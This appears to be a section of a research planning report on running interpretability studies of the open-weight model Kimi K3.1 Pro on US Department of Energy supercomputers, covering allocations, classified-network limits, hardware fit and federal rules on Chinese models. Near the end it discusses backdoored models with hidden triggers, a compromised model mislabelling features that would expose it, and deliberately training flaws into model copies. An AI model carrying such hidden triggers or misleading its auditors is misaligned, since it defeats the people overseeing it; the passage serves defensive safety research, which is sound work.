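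An INCITE proposal makes financial sense only for the largest projects. Renting GPUs for the worked study would probably cost less than the staff time to write a 15-page proposal. The largest suite would cost several million dollars to run on rented GPUs, so even a one-in-five chance of winning that much computing could justify several months of preparation, if the team would use all of it.

### NERSC and the National AI Research Resource

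DOE's third large computing centre, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, may suit the worked study better than INCITE. According to NERSC, its 2026 AI for Science call offers up to 10,000 node-hours on Perlmutter, whose GPU nodes each have four Nvidia A100s. At Nvidia's listed peak rate, each node does about 1.2 petaflops in BF16, so the worked study would take roughly 800 to 1,500 node-hours. The A100 can't multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers either, but most interpretability software was written for Nvidia GPUs. The call is open to new users, and NERSC reviews proposals as they arrive until the computing time runs out. NERSC wants novel scientific results, relevance to DOE's mission and a proof of concept, and this year's awards end on 19 January 2027. It also takes general proposals all year, though it gives out most of its time before each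 allocation year begins.

The National AI Research Resource, which NSF leads, gives US researchers time on computers owned by government agencies and companies. Its first call, in 2024, was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the programme fits a safety team's work better than any of DOE's. The team would need to check that an award let it use enough GPUs at once to hold K3.1 Pro.

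## Who can use El Capitan for unclassified work?

Almost nobody outside the US nuclear weapons programme can use El Capitan now. It has been on a classified network since March 2025, and every user needs a security clearance. Outside researchers can sometimes use Tuolumne, an unclassified computer of the same design and a tenth of the size. Tuolumne could hold more than a hundred copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, there is no open competition for time on it, so an outside team normally needs a partner at Livermore.

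### El Capitan's open period

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Frontier and Aurora belong to DOE's Office of Science. Three weapons laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) share El Capitan. LLNL (2024) describes El Capitan's main work as maintaining the aging stockpile and developing two new warheads, the W87-1 and W93. Lawrence Livermore also planned to use the machine for AI assistants trained on classified data.

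El Capitan ran unclassified work before it moved to a classified network. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that administrators got access in June 2024 and that the first users followed on an unclassified network. Livermore accepted the machine in October and was still running unclassified jobs in mid-March 2025, shortly before the move. The unclassified period lasted nine months at most, and Kimi K3 came out 16 months after it ended.

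LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) describes the best-known AI result from that period, in which ElMerFold predicted the structures of more than 41 million proteins to help develop OpenFold3, an open-source alternative to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Livermore's acceptance tests also included a neural-network benchmark. There seems to be no published account of a large language model running on El Capitan itself, before or since the move.

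Users now get time on El Capitan through an internal process called the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign. Livermore changed the process to reduce paperwork for the weapons programme's regular users, which doesn't help outside researchers. INCITE and ALCC don't cover the machine either. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) lists Aurora, Polaris, Frontier and Perlmutter, but no NNSA system.

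### What classification would do to a study of a public model

A study on El Capitan would have to follow the rules of a classified network, even though K3.1 Pro's weights and the text a team would run through the model are public.

The first obstacle is finding staff who can get accounts. LLNL's *New Account Setup* requires a Q clearance, DOE's clearance for nuclear weapons secrets, for any account on the lab's classified systems. Normally only US citizens can get this clearance. Users from outside the three weapons laboratories also need an account on a separate secure network.

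Installing and updating software would also be difficult, because a classified machine has no connection to the public internet. The team would have to bring in the 1.56 TB of weights, the inference server and every later bug fix through an approved transfer. Debugging like Shakudo's on K3 would be slow if each new version needed a transfer, and a coding agent hosted by an outside company couldn't work on the machine.

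Getting results out is harder still, because data from a classified system normally needs a review before release, even if everything that went into it was public. A reviewer can read a paper or a table of scores, but not the 21.5 trillion activation values that the worked study would capture, so releasing them would probably require a special arrangement. Even checking a few activations against a rented Nvidia server would mean moving files between classified and unclassified systems.

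These burdens make sense only if the model or the data is classified. Cleared researchers may well want to know what an assistant trained on weapons documents has learned. They could develop their methods on public models elsewhere and then bring the code in, since moving code onto a classified network is generally easier than moving results off it.

### Venado went the same way

Venado, a Los Alamos computer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, has a similar history. It opened in April 2024 and spent about a year on open research, including work on materials, DNA and the power grid. It then moved to a classified network, which had been the plan from the start, according to the lab's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025).

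By August 2025, Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, for staff at all three weapons laboratories (LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025)). OpenAI doesn't publish o3's weights and would presumably have to approve any study of the model's internals on Venado. LANL describes staff using o3 for subjects such as plutonium aging and protection against biological threats, and doesn't mention access to its activations. The laboratory has worked with OpenAI on AI safety before, so such a study is possible, but outsiders might never see the results.

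Two machines are a small sample, but both had a short open period before moving permanently to classified work. A safety team that hopes to use a future NNSA machine during its open period should have working software on the day it opens, because a six-month port could use up most of that time.

### Tuolumne

Tuolumne is more promising because it is "completely dedicated to unclassified computing" (LLNL, *LC facilities resources*). It has 1,152 nodes with four AMD MI300A chips each (4,608 in total) and a peak speed of 288.9 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic used for simulations (LLNL). In BF16, the 1,100 nodes that run ordinary jobs have a combined peak of about 4.3 exaflops.

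Besides supporting FP8, the MI300A has fast memory shared by its CPU and GPU, with a peak bandwidth of 5.3 TB a second, according to *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025). Capture code therefore wouldn't have to move activations from GPU memory to main memory, as Goodfire's code did, but a large buffer of activations would leave less room for the model.

Eight nodes per copy is a reasonable guess for K3.1 Pro, as on El Capitan. The table shows how many copies would fit.

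| Layout for K3.1 Pro | Nodes per copy | Copies on 1,100 nodes | Copies in the largest permitted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 4-bit weights, very little spare memory | 4 | 275 | 64 |
| Published 4-bit weights, room to work | 8 | 137 | 32 |
| Weights expanded to BF16 | 16 | 68 | 16 |

The largest job permitted on Tuolumne uses 256 nodes. At the efficiencies assumed for Frontier, the worked study would take roughly 250 to 480 node-hours, so a 256-node job could finish it in one or two hours, plus loading time. The captured activations would barely fit in the default 50 TB of storage.

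Small jobs can run longer on Tuolumne than on Frontier. Tuolumne allows 24 hours for any job of up to 256 nodes, while Frontier's main queue limits an eight-node job to two hours. Full fine-tuning of K3.1 Pro, which would take about 186 Frontier nodes, could also fit in one job on Tuolumne, but memory would be tight because the job shares it with the operating system.

Exploratory work is less convenient. Tuolumne has 44 nodes for interactive use, and one user can have up to 16 of them for an hour, enough for two copies of K3.1 Pro. In the main queue, LLNL allows users to log in to their nodes only to monitor a running job. A researcher who wants to keep the model loaded all day and send it experiments by hand should first ask LLNL whether that is acceptable.

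### How outsiders get time on it

Livermore doesn't run a competition for the general research community. Most routes start with someone who works there:

| Route | Who leads the project | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Computing Grand Challenge | A Livermore researcher | 25,000 to 200,000 node-hours for one year |
| Laboratory Directed Research and Development | A Livermore researcher | Time justified in the research proposal, for the length of the project |
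| Purchase | A Livermore project, which can include outside collaborators | A block of node-hours at a price LLNL gives on request |
| Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program (PSAAP) | One of nine university centres | Unclassified machines for the research that NNSA funds |

The Grand Challenge is the largest of these with published figures. *Computing Grand Challenge Program for Open Science*, by Hill, Pankajakshan and colleagues, reports that it awarded more than 5 million node-hours in 2025 on Tuolumne and three older machines. Five top-tier projects received 100,000 to 200,000 node-hours each, and 17 second-tier projects received 25,000 to 50,000 each. The top-tier projects concerned materials, drugs against a pathogen, atomic nuclei, the atmospheres of distant planets, and particle physics.

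None of the 2025 topics that Hill and colleagues list is about language models. But the judges consider the quality and extent of outside collaborations, so a safety team could strengthen a Livermore researcher's proposal. The award sizes also suit an ambitious project. At 25% of peak, training SAEs for three sites in every layer of K3.1 Pro would take about 21,000 Tuolumne node-hours, close to the bottom of the second tier. Training them at five sparsity levels would take about 105,000 node-hours, which would need a top-tier award. The worked study is far too small for either tier and would make more sense as part of an existing project.

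Grand Challenge and internal research awards have the drawback of being annual. LLNL's *Allocations* gives no such schedule for buying time, so a purchase may be quicker.

PSAAP is the main academic route, but it is narrow. In 2020, NNSA chose the nine universities for five-year agreements to work on problems relevant to its mission, and gave their students and staff access to Livermore's unclassified computers for that research (Department of Energy's *LLNL to Provide Supercomputing Resources to Universities Selected by NNSA* (2020)). They include MIT, Stanford and the Universities of Maryland and Illinois. The original five years are over, although LLNL still lists all nine on its account page. An interpretability group at one of these universities could use its computer time for Kimi only if it showed that the study served the centre's funded research.

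There seems to be no published total for the time outsiders have received on Tuolumne. LLNL slides on PSAAP track each university's monthly use, but they also list Dane, a cluster without GPUs, among the centres' resources. Some of the universities' time is therefore of no use for running a model as large as K3.1 Pro.

An outside collaborator also needs a Livermore host to request the account. Non-US citizens go through an additional process. People from countries that the US government considers sensitive don't routinely get access to the most capable machines on one of the laboratory's unclassified networks, but they can request access to some computers on another network. Many AI safety teams are international, so a team should find out early which of its members could log in to Tuolumne.

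Work done on Tuolumne is easier to publish than work done on El Capitan, but it may still need review. According to LLNL's *Using El Capitan Systems*, anyone who uses pre-release software on these machines, including Tuolumne, should send papers, presentations and data to the computing centre for review before making them public. A team that used only finished software could avoid this, though a new model may need a version of AMD's libraries so recent that it is still pre-release. Results from Tuolumne have been published outside the lab. For example, *Communication-free Sampling and 4D Hybrid Parallelism for Scalable Mini-batch GNN Training* (2026) reports tests of its software on Tuolumne, Frontier and Perlmutter.

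### Language models on the same chips

The weapons laboratories have trained language models on smaller computers with MI300A chips. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a project to build one model from data that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia can't easily share. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. A central program averages the copies' weights and sends the result back for another round, so each laboratory's data stays on site.

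The tests trained Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on public scientific papers, which stood in for the laboratories' own data. On 16 nodes with MI300As, the largest model trained at 638 tokens a second per chip, about 27% of the chip's BF16 peak and close to the 25% assumed for the worked study. Sixteen nodes with Nvidia H100s reached 391 tokens a second per GPU, but that run split the model differently, so this isn't a clean comparison of the chips. The results still suggest that the MI300A can train an ordinary model at a respectable speed.

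Reliability was worse. Carlson reports frequent timeouts on the MI300A and says the training software, Torchtitan, changed so quickly that a working version was hard to maintain. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on all the papers at one site took 38 hours, and the federated version was still unfinished. K3.1 Pro is 40 times larger and much less conventional, so a team should expect at least as much trouble.

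University researchers have used these chips through Livermore colleagues. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) modified models of about a billion parameters to run some of their layers repeatedly. Two of the ten authors work at Livermore, and all the training ran on MI300As. In one experiment, four chips did about 10²⁰ operations in 48 hours. At that rate, the worked study would take around 430 node-hours, within the range estimated above. The paper doesn't name the computer, but it shows the kind of partnership a safety team would need.

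The other NNSA machines with these chips are harder to access or too specialized. RZAdams, about a ninth as fast as Tuolumne, is on a more restricted network at Livermore, and El Dorado is at Sandia. Neither RZAdams nor El Dorado seems to have a public application route. A third system, also at Livermore, is reserved for biological defence (Data Center Dynamics' *DoD launches new biological defense supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore lab*).

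### Is a Livermore partnership worth the effort?

El Capitan's design is probably the best suited of the three to the largest open-weight models because it has the most existing software to build on. Tuolumne has the same hardware and can be used without a clearance. Its jobs can run for a day, and it has more memory than almost any safety team could use.

But none of this hardware exists to serve outside researchers, and a team without a contact at Livermore needs more than a good proposal to get access. For the worked study, renting GPUs is easier than arranging a host, accounts and an allocation. Arranging access makes more sense for a suite covering every layer, or for a team that already works with someone at the laboratory, such as Menon.

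Such a team could do much of the port on rented MI300X servers before asking for time on Tuolumne. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* also reports access to MI300As at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. A working demonstration would give a Livermore host something concrete to support and leave mainly the multi-node setup to test on Tuolumne.

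## May Chinese open-weight models be run on DOE machines?

A federal order effectively bars DeepSeek's models from Frontier, Aurora and Tuolumne. No federal ban seems to name Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, so a team can probably study Kimi K3.1 Pro if the laboratory's security staff approve. These rules matter because the three largest open-weight models are all Chinese, and the largest American one has about a third as many parameters as K3.1 Pro.

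### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

The strictest rule is the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated 24 July 2026. DHS made it public only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products from agency computer systems, according to the terms quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The same applies to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations." DHS issued the order under a 2018 supply-chain security law that lets the government exclude risky suppliers.

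The order covers the systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). DOE, which owns Frontier, Aurora and Tuolumne, is a civilian agency. The order exempts national security systems, which presumably include El Capitan on its classified network, but a team without clearances can't use that machine.

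Downloaded weights probably count as a DeepSeek product. DHS evidently had the models in mind as well as the company's online service and phone app, because it warns that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Most of the risks it lists concern the service and app, which collect personal information and can send it to servers in China. Those risks don't apply to weights stored on Frontier, but a team should still assume that the order covers DeepSeek V4-Pro's weights unless DOE says otherwise.

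The phrase about third-party products is harder to interpret. It almost certainly covers a copy of V4-Pro that another company has fine-tuned or compressed. It might also cover models that only use DeepSeek's published code or designs. Kimi K2's download included model code adapted from DeepSeek's, and 24 of K3's layers use the compressed attention that DeepSeek introduced. Even vLLM can use a DeepSeek library, DeepEP, to exchange tokens between experts. A reading this broad would affect much of the software for running any large MoE model, including American ones, so DHS probably didn't intend it. A team that wants to study Kimi should still ask DOE how it reads the phrase.

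### Does the order reach laboratories that contractors run?

DHS addressed the order to agencies, but private contractors run Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore for DOE. A clause in federal contracts may extend the order to them. The clause bars contractors from supplying or using, in their contract work, any product that an applicable order prohibits, according to the law firm PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Contractors must also check a government website for new orders during the contract, so a future order on another Chinese developer could affect a project already under way.

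Lawyers don't agree on what counts as "use". After an earlier order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, the National Law Review noted that contractors could only guess what the word covered. Some cases must be borderline, such as an employee trying a chatbot at home, but running a DeepSeek model on a laboratory's main supercomputer doesn't look like one of them.

An agency can request an exception in writing within 60 days. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission or a national interest, and it can propose other safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides. The window closed on 22 September if it runs from the order's date, or is about to close, on 19 December, if it runs from publication. Looking for hidden flaws in a widely used model might well serve the national interest, but the request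 would have to come from DOE, not the safety team, so DOE would have to want the study enough to argue for it.

The order doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, The Korea Times, 2026). A privately funded team can therefore still study V4-Pro on rented GPUs.

### DOE's own rules

DOE restricted DeepSeek more than a year before the DHS order. It sent guidance to its chief information officers on 28 March 2025, and on 17 April it told Battelle Energy Alliance, the company that runs Idaho National Laboratory, to follow that guidance. Battelle Energy Alliance's *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* (2025) extended the rules to its subcontractors and their subcontractors, effective immediately. The letter covers DeepSeek products on any "DOE asset", such as a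 laptop, which would presumably include a DOE-owned supercomputer.

This episode is the best evidence that such bans can apply to contractor-run laboratories. It concerns only one laboratory, but DOE could give Oak Ridge and Argonne the same instruction, and may have done so already. Such an instruction could also bind a university group working under a laboratory subcontract.

DOE let two laboratories study DeepSeek under controls and with full documentation. Bridget Carper, a DOE deputy chief information officer, described the work at an event covered in FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*, but didn't name the laboratories. They compared the model with alternatives they already had and found some potential benefits. Carper said testing open models and understanding how they perform was valuable, and that DOE might approve some elements of DeepSeek as a result.

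The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on almost every measure, according to GovConExec.

Both cases show that officials can see a reason to run a model they don't want employees to use. They are weaker precedents for an outside safety team, because DOE's own laboratories and a government centre did the work, seem to have tested performance rather than internals, and did so before the DHS order.

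DOE's general policy on generative AI, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more permissive. It was approved on 29 December and names no country or model. It exempts basic and applied research unless the goal is to develop particular applications for the department or the nation, such as those of the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to use AI in science. The worked study looks like basic research because its aim is to find out what K3.1 Pro represents. A project to build a lie detector for DOE's own AI assistants might not be exempt, even if it used the same activations.

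The research exemption removes only the requirements that this DOE policy adds. DOE's existing security and purchasing rules still apply, and the policy refers back to them for contractors' use of AI. The exemption also can't override a DHS order, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to study DeepSeek.

Where the policy does apply, an open-source model needs a "rigorous security assessment" in place of the usual authorization. The laboratory's chief information security officer, or the official who authorizes its systems, must approve the assessment process. DOE also wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to decide which risks to accept. Someone at Oak Ridge or Argonne, rather than in Washington, would therefore probably decide whether to allow Kimi. That should make the process quicker, but the two laboratories could reach different decisions.

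The policy also calls for controls on who can use and fine-tune models. A team that trains hidden flaws into K3.1 Pro should restrict access to the flawed copies even if its research is exempt.

### Where this leaves Kimi and Qwen

None of these measures names Moonshot or Alibaba. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), published in mid-October, described the government's approach as a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Some people had expected the Commerce Department to put Chinese developers on its Entity List for allegedly training on American models' outputs, but it hadn't done so by then. The Entity List restricts exports to a company, so a listing wouldn't by itself make downloading the company's weights illegal, but it would probably make a laboratory's security staff more reluctant to approve them.

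But the two companies are under growing scrutiny. Both appear in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), along with DeepSeek and MiniMax. In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. An order like the one on DeepSeek could follow with little warning, since DHS took almost three months to publish that order.

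The models that DOE facilities use now are weak evidence of what they would allow. Argonne's inference service offers no Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek models, but the reason could be caution, lack of demand or hardware limits. The DOE projects closest to this kind of work, such as Jacobson's on Frontier, have mostly used Llama models, which are American. A team that proposes using Kimi therefore has no obvious precedent to cite.

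The research team should ask OLCF or ALCF for written approval before it starts porting K3.1 Pro, and the request should list the exact files and code the team plans to use. For Tuolumne, the team's host at Livermore should make the request. Livermore is a weapons laboratory and may well be stricter than the open-science facilities.

### What the House committees want

The House investigation ended with a joint report on 20 November 2026. It has no legal force, but Congress or the administration could turn its proposals into rules. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names five of its 12 recommendations:

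- Start an initiative to build American open-weight models.
- Set a standard for where models come from.
- Create an AI bill of materials, which would list the models and other components inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The last two could have opposite effects on DOE. Contractors run the national laboratories, so a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could remove Kimi and Qwen from Frontier and Aurora unless it exempted research. But systematic evaluation requires somebody to run the models, and DOE's laboratories are obvious candidates. A safety team might do better to propose its work as part of such an evaluation than to ask for special permission.

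A finding by the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee supports this. They concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, which is the usual argument for interpretability research. The SAE results in *AuditBench* suggest that interpretability may miss such differences too, but the committees' concern is hard to address without access to the model's internals.

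China could also impose restrictions. The committees cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. Copies already downloaded would still work, so a team planning a project for 2027 or 2028 should probably download K3.1 Pro's weights now.

### How risky is an offline copy?

The strongest argument for allowing these studies is that model weights can't send data to China by themselves. On Frontier, a job would have to use OLCF's proxy to send anything out. American companies also use Chinese models widely, and the House committees found that much of this use is hard to track. If K3.1 Pro has a dangerous flaw, keeping it off Frontier would protect Frontier but not those companies.

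The supply-chain concerns don't disappear when a model runs offline. How serious they are depends on what the team does with it:

| Concern | Does it affect activation capture on Frontier? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or results reach China | Only if the job connects to the internet | Leave the proxy off |
| Code shipped with the weights is malicious | Yes, if the team runs it | Load only the weight files and use reviewed code |
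| The model has a hidden harmful behaviour | Very little, because the model only reads text | Don't give it tools or run code that it writes |
| Altered copies spread under other names | Only if the team releases a fine-tuned model | Label the model's origin and limit access |

Custom code is the most direct of these risks. Many open models come with Python files that define their architecture or tokenizer, and Hugging Face's library can run these files through a common setting, trust_remote_code. The code has the user's permissions, so it could read or delete the project's other files. Weights in the safetensors format are much safer to load because they contain only arrays of numbers and a short description. A team on Frontier or Aurora would have to write much of K3's model code in PyTorch anyway, so it could avoid most of Moonshot's code with little extra work. It should also read the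 tokenizer's code, which is easy to forget.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could in principle build in a trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. In a capture run, the model cannot act on such a trigger, because the program only saves its vectors. The danger is greater if K3.1 Pro writes programs for the team or chooses the next experiment as an agent. Using a different model for those jobs would be sensible, as it would for labelling features, since a compromised model might mislabel the features that reveal its hidden behaviour.

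With these precautions, the case for allowing activation capture looks much stronger than the case against it. That isn't true of using Kimi as a coding assistant inside a laboratory, which is closer to what officials seem worried about. A security officer may still prefer one rule for all Chinese models, because it is easier to enforce and officers aren't penalized for rejecting a study.

### What would a team lose with an American model?

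| Model | Position on Frontier and Aurora |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Off limits unless DOE obtains an exception |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 | No ban names them, but the team should get written approval |
| Mistral Large 4 | Outside the measures on Chinese models, though a laboratory may review foreign software |
| Inkling, Muse Spark Open and Nemotron 3 Ultra | Outside these measures, with ordinary security rules |

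Inkling is the largest American open-weight model. The model from the French company Mistral is slightly larger, but the difference is too small to justify any extra paperwork. Muse Spark Open is smaller than Inkling, but Lambert considers it the strongest American open model, so it may be the better choice for studying advanced behaviour.

Inkling would also take less compute to study than K3.1 Pro because it has fewer active parameters. Capturing its activations over 3 billion tokens would take roughly 180 to 390 Frontier node-hours, about 40% of what K3.1 Pro needs.

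The loss in size may matter less than it seems, because the broad misalignment and evaluation awareness described earlier appeared in models with 235 billion to a trillion parameters, and Inkling and Muse Spark Open are within that range. But all those results came from Chinese models, so a team would first have to check whether the American ones behave the same way.

The loss in ability is harder to make up, because even Muse Spark Open ranks behind the older K3. If a behaviour appears only in models that can carry out long tasks well, a weaker model may not show it. Researchers also cannot learn whether Kimi itself has a hidden flaw by studying an American model.

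A team could run the worked study on rented GPUs and use Frontier or Aurora for large suites of SAEs on Inkling or Muse Spark Open. The rules would then mostly restrict comparisons between models, which are among the best uses of a DOE machine. A team comparing K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4-Pro there would have to drop DeepSeek and get approval for the other two. Replacing DeepSeek with Inkling would keep the comparison useful and could show whether Chinese and American models learn the same features.

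## Do DOE's newer AI supercomputers change the answer?

The newer machines remove most of the technical obstacles, but outside researchers may find it harder to get time on them than on Frontier. Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro on one node, and its GPUs can multiply 4-bit numbers. The worked study would take fewer than 100 node-hours there. But half of Lux's time goes to DOE's own AI programme, and the other half goes to paying partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours. The other large machines are late or not due yet.

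### Which machines have arrived

DOE announced five large machines between May and October 2025. AMD supplies the GPUs for the two at Oak Ridge, and Nvidia supplies them for the two at Argonne and the one at Berkeley.

| Machine | GPUs | GPU memory | Promised for | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 2.3 TB per node | Early 2026 | Open since November |
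| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI430X, number not listed | Not listed | 2028 | Not due yet |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Depends on the Blackwell version | First half of 2026 | No sign that it has opened |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Depends on the Blackwell version | No date | No sign that it has opened |
| Doudna (Berkeley) | Nvidia Rubin, number not listed | Up to 288 GB per GPU | 2026 | Users expected in 2027 |

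The MI355X, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs all multiply FP8 and FP4 numbers. The MI430X very likely does too, since SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it as combining the features of supercomputer processors with AI capabilities.

Lux arrived at least half a year late. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) promised it for early 2026, and AMD later expected funded projects to start on it in October. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on 20 November that it was live. A few days earlier, Lux had entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The ranking measures speed in high-precision arithmetic, so it understates Lux's value for AI. Lux has about a twentieth as many nodes as Frontier but roughly two-thirds of its peak BF16 speed.

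Discovery, which will replace Frontier, is due to be delivered in 2028, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers*. SiliconANGLE reports that it will be compatible with Frontier's software, so a port of K3.1 Pro to Frontier might still be useful on Discovery.

At Argonne, Equinox appears to have missed its expected date. NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages." Solstice is a much bigger project, at 200 megawatts according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gives no delivery date for it.

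Verdict gives the combined speed of Equinox and Solstice as 2,200 exaflops, or 20 petaflops per GPU. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* says such figures almost certainly refer to FP4 or FP8, so they aren't comparable with the ratings of older supercomputers. The useful peak for BF16 work is probably about an eighth of the quoted speed.

Argonne has some newer Nvidia hardware. DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak* reports that the US has switched on a supercomputer with 2,688 Nvidia chips, on which AI agents will run scientific experiments. The number matches Tara, the largest system in Argonne's inference service, which has 672 nodes with four GH200 chips each. Four Tara nodes have 1,536 GB of GPU memory, just short of the 1.56 TB in K3's files, so one copy of K3.1 Pro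 would need at least five nodes, and eight would be more comfortable. The GH200 can't multiply FP4 numbers, but it is from the same generation as the H200, on which vLLM has verified K3. The worked study would take roughly 250 to 470 node-hours on Tara, but the inference service doesn't give users access to activations.

Doudna seems further along than Equinox. Berkeley Lab announced the contract with Dell in May 2025, with delivery planned for 2026 (Berkeley Lab's *DOE announces new supercomputer powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025)). NERSC and Dell have rehearsed the installation on Cech, a small early system with 144 Blackwell GPUs, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). Construction is expected to finish in late 2026 and users to get access in 2027, according to Particle News' *DOE unveils Doudna, an AI-integrated supercomputer at Berkeley Lab*. If each of Doudna's GPUs has 288 GB of memory,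 the maximum listed in Converge Digest's *U.S. Taps Dell and NVIDIA to Build Doudna Supercomputer*, six of them could hold K3.1 Pro's weights.

### The worked study on Lux

Each Lux node has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, or 2,304 GB in total. K3.1 Pro's weights would leave about 740 GB free, and the batch of 64 texts described earlier needs about 36 GB. The model therefore fits on one node, so traffic between GPUs doesn't have to cross the slower network between nodes. Goodfire used the same layout for Kimi K2 Thinking.

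OLCF lists each GPU at 5 petaflops in FP8. The BF16 rate is half that, so a node peaks at about 20 petaflops, 13 times as much as a Frontier node. As before, the table assumes that capture runs at 11% to 25% of peak and dense SAE training at 25%.

| Work on K3.1 Pro | Frontier node-hours | Lux node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capture one layer over 3 billion tokens | 450 to 1,000 | 35 to 79 |
| Train one SAE with a million features | 200 | 15 |
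| SAEs for three sites in every layer | 55,000 | 4,200 |
| The same at five sparsity levels | 270,000 | 21,000 |
| The same with 16 billion tokens | 1.5 million | 112,000 |

One Lux node could finish the worked study in two to four days, and eight nodes could do it in 6 to 12 hours.

The MI355X mostly removes the number-format problem, because it can multiply numbers in both formats K3 was trained with, 4-bit for weights and 8-bit for activations. A team still has to check its settings, because vLLM leaves the activations entering the experts at 16 bits by default on these GPUs.

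The missing-kernel problem also shrinks. vLLM's recipe for K3 on AMD hardware requires at least eight MI350X or MI355X GPUs, the number in one Lux node. A team could start from that recipe instead of rewriting linear attention and attention residuals in plain PyTorch. The team may still run into problems. Shakudo found a serious bug in AMD's kernel library when it ran K3, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was extremely slow on the MI355X for its first few weeks.

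Some work remains on any machine. *vLLM-Lens* would need changes to capture all of K3's attention-residual data, and a team that wanted gradients or fine-tuning would have to get K3's backward pass working on AMD GPUs.

With a working backward pass, fine-tuning would be much easier on Lux than on Frontier. With the frozen weights in 4 bits, a LoRA run that leaves the routed experts unchanged needs about 1.6 TB, so it would fit on one node. For full fine-tuning, each node could hold three of K3's 93 layers and their training state, so the model would take 31 nodes instead of the 186 needed on Frontier. At 128 examples per training step, the shorter pipeline would also reduce the ratio of idle to useful time from 72% to 23%.

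Lux could also suit exploratory research. It runs Kubernetes, which can keep services running continuously, as well as Slurm. OLCF says it may set some nodes aside for persistent services. Keeping one copy of K3.1 Pro loaded all year would take 8,760 node-hours, or 0.25% of Lux's annual total. A service like NDIF's, which gives access to activations, would be a good use of that time, though OLCF would have to agree to run it.

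### Using Lux and Frontier together

Lux shares Frontier's Orion file system, and OLCF suggests that projects with time on both machines create datasets on Frontier and use them for training on Lux. Interpretability researchers might do better to capture K3.1 Pro's activations on Lux instead, where existing software can run the model, and then use Frontier to train SAEs, which is mostly ordinary matrix multiplication.

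The team would then not need to port K3.1 Pro to Frontier for the largest suites. Capturing 16 billion tokens would take about 190 to 420 Lux node-hours, and nearly all the remaining computing would be SAE training on Frontier. The team would need awards on both machines, which may be harder to get than one. If it couldn't get time on Lux, it could capture the activations on rented GPUs and transfer them to Orion.

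Each Lux node has over 24 TB of local flash, so two nodes could hold all 43 TB for a single layer while a job runs.

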